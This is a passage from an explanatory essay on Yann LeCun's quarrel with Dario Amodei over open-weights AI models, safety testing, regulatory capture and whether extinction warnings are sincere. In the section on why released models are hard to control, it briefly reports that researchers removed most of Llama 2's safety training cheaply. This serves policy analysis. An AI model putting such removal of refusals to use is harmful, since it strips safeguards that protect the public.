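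Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He instead asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

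Those measures would still affect open models. Chinese companies currently dominate open models, so fewer chips and less distillation would make those models weaker. (Jensen Huang, the letter's organiser, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips.) Mandatory tests would also be harder for open models to pass, even if the rules were identical. For example, a model might know how to make a dangerous virus but refuse to explain it. A company that sells access to the model might pass the test because of that refusal, but the developer of an open model couldn't rely on it, since anyone with a copy can train the refusal away. Above some level of ability, open models might all fail until researchers invent safeguards that survive tampering. Amodei mentions research that might produce such safeguards.

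LeCun is therefore wrong to say that Amodei has tried to make all open models illegal. He could more fairly say that Amodei's tests might prevent the release of the most capable ones.

### Why a released model is hard to control

A language model's weights are a file of numbers that also encode the refusals its developer trained into it, so anyone who has the file can change them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one graphics processor and less than $200. A company can correct a dangerous closed model the same afternoon, but it can't recall an open one, as Bengio pointed out in his 2024 essay.

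The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, lists these problems alongside the benefits of open weights, which help research and competition and let people adapt the models and run them privately. According to NDTV, the report also puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. That gap supports both sides, because it suggests that keeping a dangerous ability closed delays its spread for only a limited time, but also that an ability which worries people today could be available to everyone by next year.

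LeCun doesn't think delaying rivals' access to research is worth much. In a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson, he answered the worry that open research helps rivals such as China. Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) reported his view that if the West restricted its research, rivals would "still get access—just with a delay", and the West would lose the benefit of other people's ideas. When Thompson asked about restricting a model as powerful as Llama, LeCun replied that openness is also safer, because it fosters diversity. But a delay could be very useful against cyberattacks, because companies could use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything as good. It would help less with biology. Amodei fears that an AI could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to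 develop and distribute even when everything goes well.

### What LeCun wants instead

LeCun still accepted rules for particular uses, as he had in Paris. "Regulating product deployment is fine," he wrote in November 2023, and he considered it necessary where lives depend on the product, as with driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development. Regulating deployment works well for a car or a medical scanner because inspectors can visit the manufacturer. It works less well for an anonymous person who has downloaded a model and isn't selling a product. The police can arrest him after he misuses it, but that is too late for the worst kinds of misuse.

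LeCun expects AI assistants to supply nearly all the information people receive, and he thinks that if a few companies in the United States and China own them, those companies' biases will shape what everybody reads. This concern, which has little to do with extinction, is his main reason for keeping models open. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

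He is promoting an alternative called Project Tapestry, which would let countries, universities and companies train one model together without sharing their data:

1. Each partner takes a copy of the shared model and trains it further on its own material, such as a national library's books.
2. It sends back the model's new numbers, and the books stay where they are.
3. The project combines everyone's numbers into an improved shared model.
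4. Anyone can download the result and adapt it to their own language, laws or customers.

The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Japan.

The argument about the danger to democracy is serious, and someone could accept it while also believing that AI might end humanity. The two concerns conflict less than they seem to. An assistant that answers questions in Kazakh and knows Kazakh literature doesn't need to be good at designing viruses, so most of what LeCun wants from open models would still be possible if governments restricted only models with dangerous abilities. The conflict gets worse if useful abilities turn out to be hard to separate from dangerous ones, or if officials start to interpret "dangerous" broadly.

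LeCun briefly addressed the security worry in the UN speech. He called the dangers "very widely overstated" and acknowledged that some of his friends disagree.

### The Ottoman printing press

On 22 November 2026 LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had been hyping the dangers since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, so that open models would become illegal "and *he* would stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire, which he said had banned the printing press for Arabic to keep control of religious dogma.

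LeCun had told the story in March 2024, in the podcast excerpt *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (Lex Clips, 2024), but with a different explanation. He said he used to believe the ban was about dogma, until the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI told him that it protected the calligraphers, who made their living by copying books. That version suits his argument better because it describes regulatory capture, in which an established trade uses the state to keep out a cheaper competitor.

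Historians have questioned whether the ban existed. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz argued in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that this story comes from later European writers and nobody has produced good evidence of the decrees. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, and in 1588 Sultan Murad III permitted merchants to sell Arabic books printed in Europe. NDTV reports that Arabic printing took place in Aleppo in 1706, two decades before Ahmed III authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika's press in the capital. That authorisation did exclude religious books, but Arabic printing may have spread slowly partly because readers preferred manuscripts.

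At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, LeCun also mentioned the Catholic Church's resistance to printing, French Tech Journal reported. That example is easier to defend, since the Church published a list of forbidden books for four centuries.

Even with more accurate history, the comparison would only partly hold. It assumes that language models spread knowledge as books do, which is reasonable for a chatbot that explains tax law. But unlike a book about picking locks, an agent can break into a computer by itself. LeCun also said in the UN speech that these systems can "invent new things a little bit" in coding and mathematics, which would mean they do more than distribute what people already know.

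### The attacks on Amodei and effective altruism

Since 2025 LeCun has directed the charge of self-interest mainly at Amodei, but he hasn't settled on Amodei's motive. In June 2025 he wrote on Threads that Amodei was a "doomer" who kept working on AGI anyway. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun saw two possible explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a huge superiority complex and thought only he was enlightened enough to have such a tool.

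Anthropic has given a third explanation since its early days, which is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it may be better for cautious people to be among those who build it. This belief is very convenient for someone who owns part of an AI company, but it may still be sincere, and it is not obviously stupid.

In the *Fortune* interview of October 2026, LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy", Forlini reported. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an Argentine opinion column about the interview, says LeCun also called Amodei "honest". Less than two months later, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating to stay in control. Amodei could be deluded and also want control, but if he honestly believes that AI might kill everyone, he isn't inventing the danger to get control.

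LeCun's reference to GPT-2 has more substance. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research leader, at first withheld the full model because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The alarm looks excessive now, and people can reasonably consider it when they judge later warnings.

He also blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It focused largely on global poverty at first, but many members later turned to threats to humanity's future, including AI. LeCun told *Fortune* that the movement was "super toxic" and that "paranoia" led its followers in AI companies to make poor decisions. He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement.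 In a September lecture at Sciences Po, he brought up the foundation's role in financing Anthropic, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Constantin notes that Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

The connections are real, and a close group of friends, relatives and funders can talk itself into a mistake. But those connections are evidence of shared conviction, which makes the profit motive less necessary to explain the warnings. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that employees "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

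People who support a regulation out of conviction can also be allied with people who profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal liquor while the shops were shut. LeCun's accusation is most plausible in this form, which doesn't require anyone to lie about extinction. This is roughly what he meant when he told Hinton and Bengio that they were inadvertently helping large companies.

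### Whether the warnings pay

LeCun has described the warnings as both good and bad for business. In May 2026 he told Axios that people should not listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he told *Fortune* that Amodei's and Altman's talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

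Whether extinction warnings serve large companies may depend on the audience. An investor who hears that a model is dangerously powerful may think mainly about its power, while a parent thinks about the danger.

The warnings may have hurt Anthropic. The *Financial Times* found that in 2026 about 5 in every 1,000 words from the company and its chief executive concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics said the company had helped bring this on itself, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The loss shows that frightening a government is a risky way to get favourable rules, though it doesn't prove good faith, because a plan to profit from fear could have gone wrong.

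### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose LeCun could prove that a company leader warns about extinction only for money. Some invented numbers show how much that should change anyone's mind. Before hearing from anyone, you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. An honest expert would warn you with 90% probability if it is real, and with 20% probability if it isn't, since experts make mistakes. After an honest warning, your estimate should be

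(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33%

Then you learn that this speaker would have warned you with 90% probability either way, because fear is good for business. The calculation becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%

The speaker's motive cancels the warning as evidence, so a listener's estimate of the danger should return to the 10% it was before the warning. Going lower requires an argument about AI. The listener also needs to consider warnings from people who had less to gain, such as Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out.

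The same reasoning applies to LeCun's reassurances. While he worked at Meta, the company benefited when people thought open models were safe. But he helped to make Meta's policy rather than merely repeating it. French Tech Journal reports that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2, and that LeCun argued vehemently for release until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. The Decoder reasonably argues that a scientist of his standing could choose his employer, so his statements probably reflected his beliefs.

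LeCun now competes with the companies he criticises. His startup, AMI Labs, has more to offer investors if language models are a dead end and their makers are deluded. Nvidia, which led the campaign for open weights, is one of its backers, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is another, but he was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a list of investors is not a reliable guide to anyone's opinions.

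LeCun opposes rules that apply only to enormous training runs as strongly as before, which counts in his favour because such rules would probably affect AMI Labs much less than they would have affected Meta. Some models in AMI Labs' field are small enough to train on one graphics processor.

LeCun no longer speaks for Meta. The company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about losing control of superintelligence on the day LeCun posted about the Ottomans. Wang also objected to any "handover" of society to AI, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He defended Meta's record, including its decision to delay its Muse model by months for safety reasons.

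Meta had become less open with its best models by 2026, so a cynic could read its AI chief's warning as support for LeCun's theory. But Meta had also signed the July letter, and Wang criticised the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and called for the whole industry, including Meta, to change course. In October 2023 LeCun had praised Meta for not lying about existential risk. Either Wang, his successor as head of Meta's AI work, has started to lie, or someone can hold that job and believe the danger is real.

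### Whether the warnings depress teenagers

LeCun complained to Axios that warnings about jobs and extinction depress "a small proportion" of high-school students. He gave no number, so the claim would be true if the warnings depressed only a handful of students, and they surely depress more than that. Hardly any evidence addresses whether the warnings cause much depression.

Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, looked for research on how warnings about jobs affect high-school students and found none. The closest evidence was a Gallup poll in which 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier. The rise is large, but anger isn't depression, and most people in that age range have left high school. They may be worrying about work, cheating or fake videos. To test LeCun's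 claim, researchers would have to ask students which warnings they had seen, measure their symptoms, and follow them over time. Even then, depression might be what leads some students to read frightening articles more often.

There is better evidence that fear of AI can distress adults. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. These people know the technology well, so headlines probably didn't mislead them. The fear has also reached people outside the industry. *Perfil* reports that during LeCun's interview in a New York café, a woman at the next table learned what he did and asked whether AI was going to kill us.

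Research on climate change makes LeCun's worry about teenagers more plausible. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 59% were very or extremely worried about the climate, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. They also linked the distress to a belief that governments were failing to respond. If fear of AI works similarly, telling teenagers that the danger is preposterous might calm those who trust LeCun, while those who trust Hinton might feel better if they saw adults doing something about the danger.
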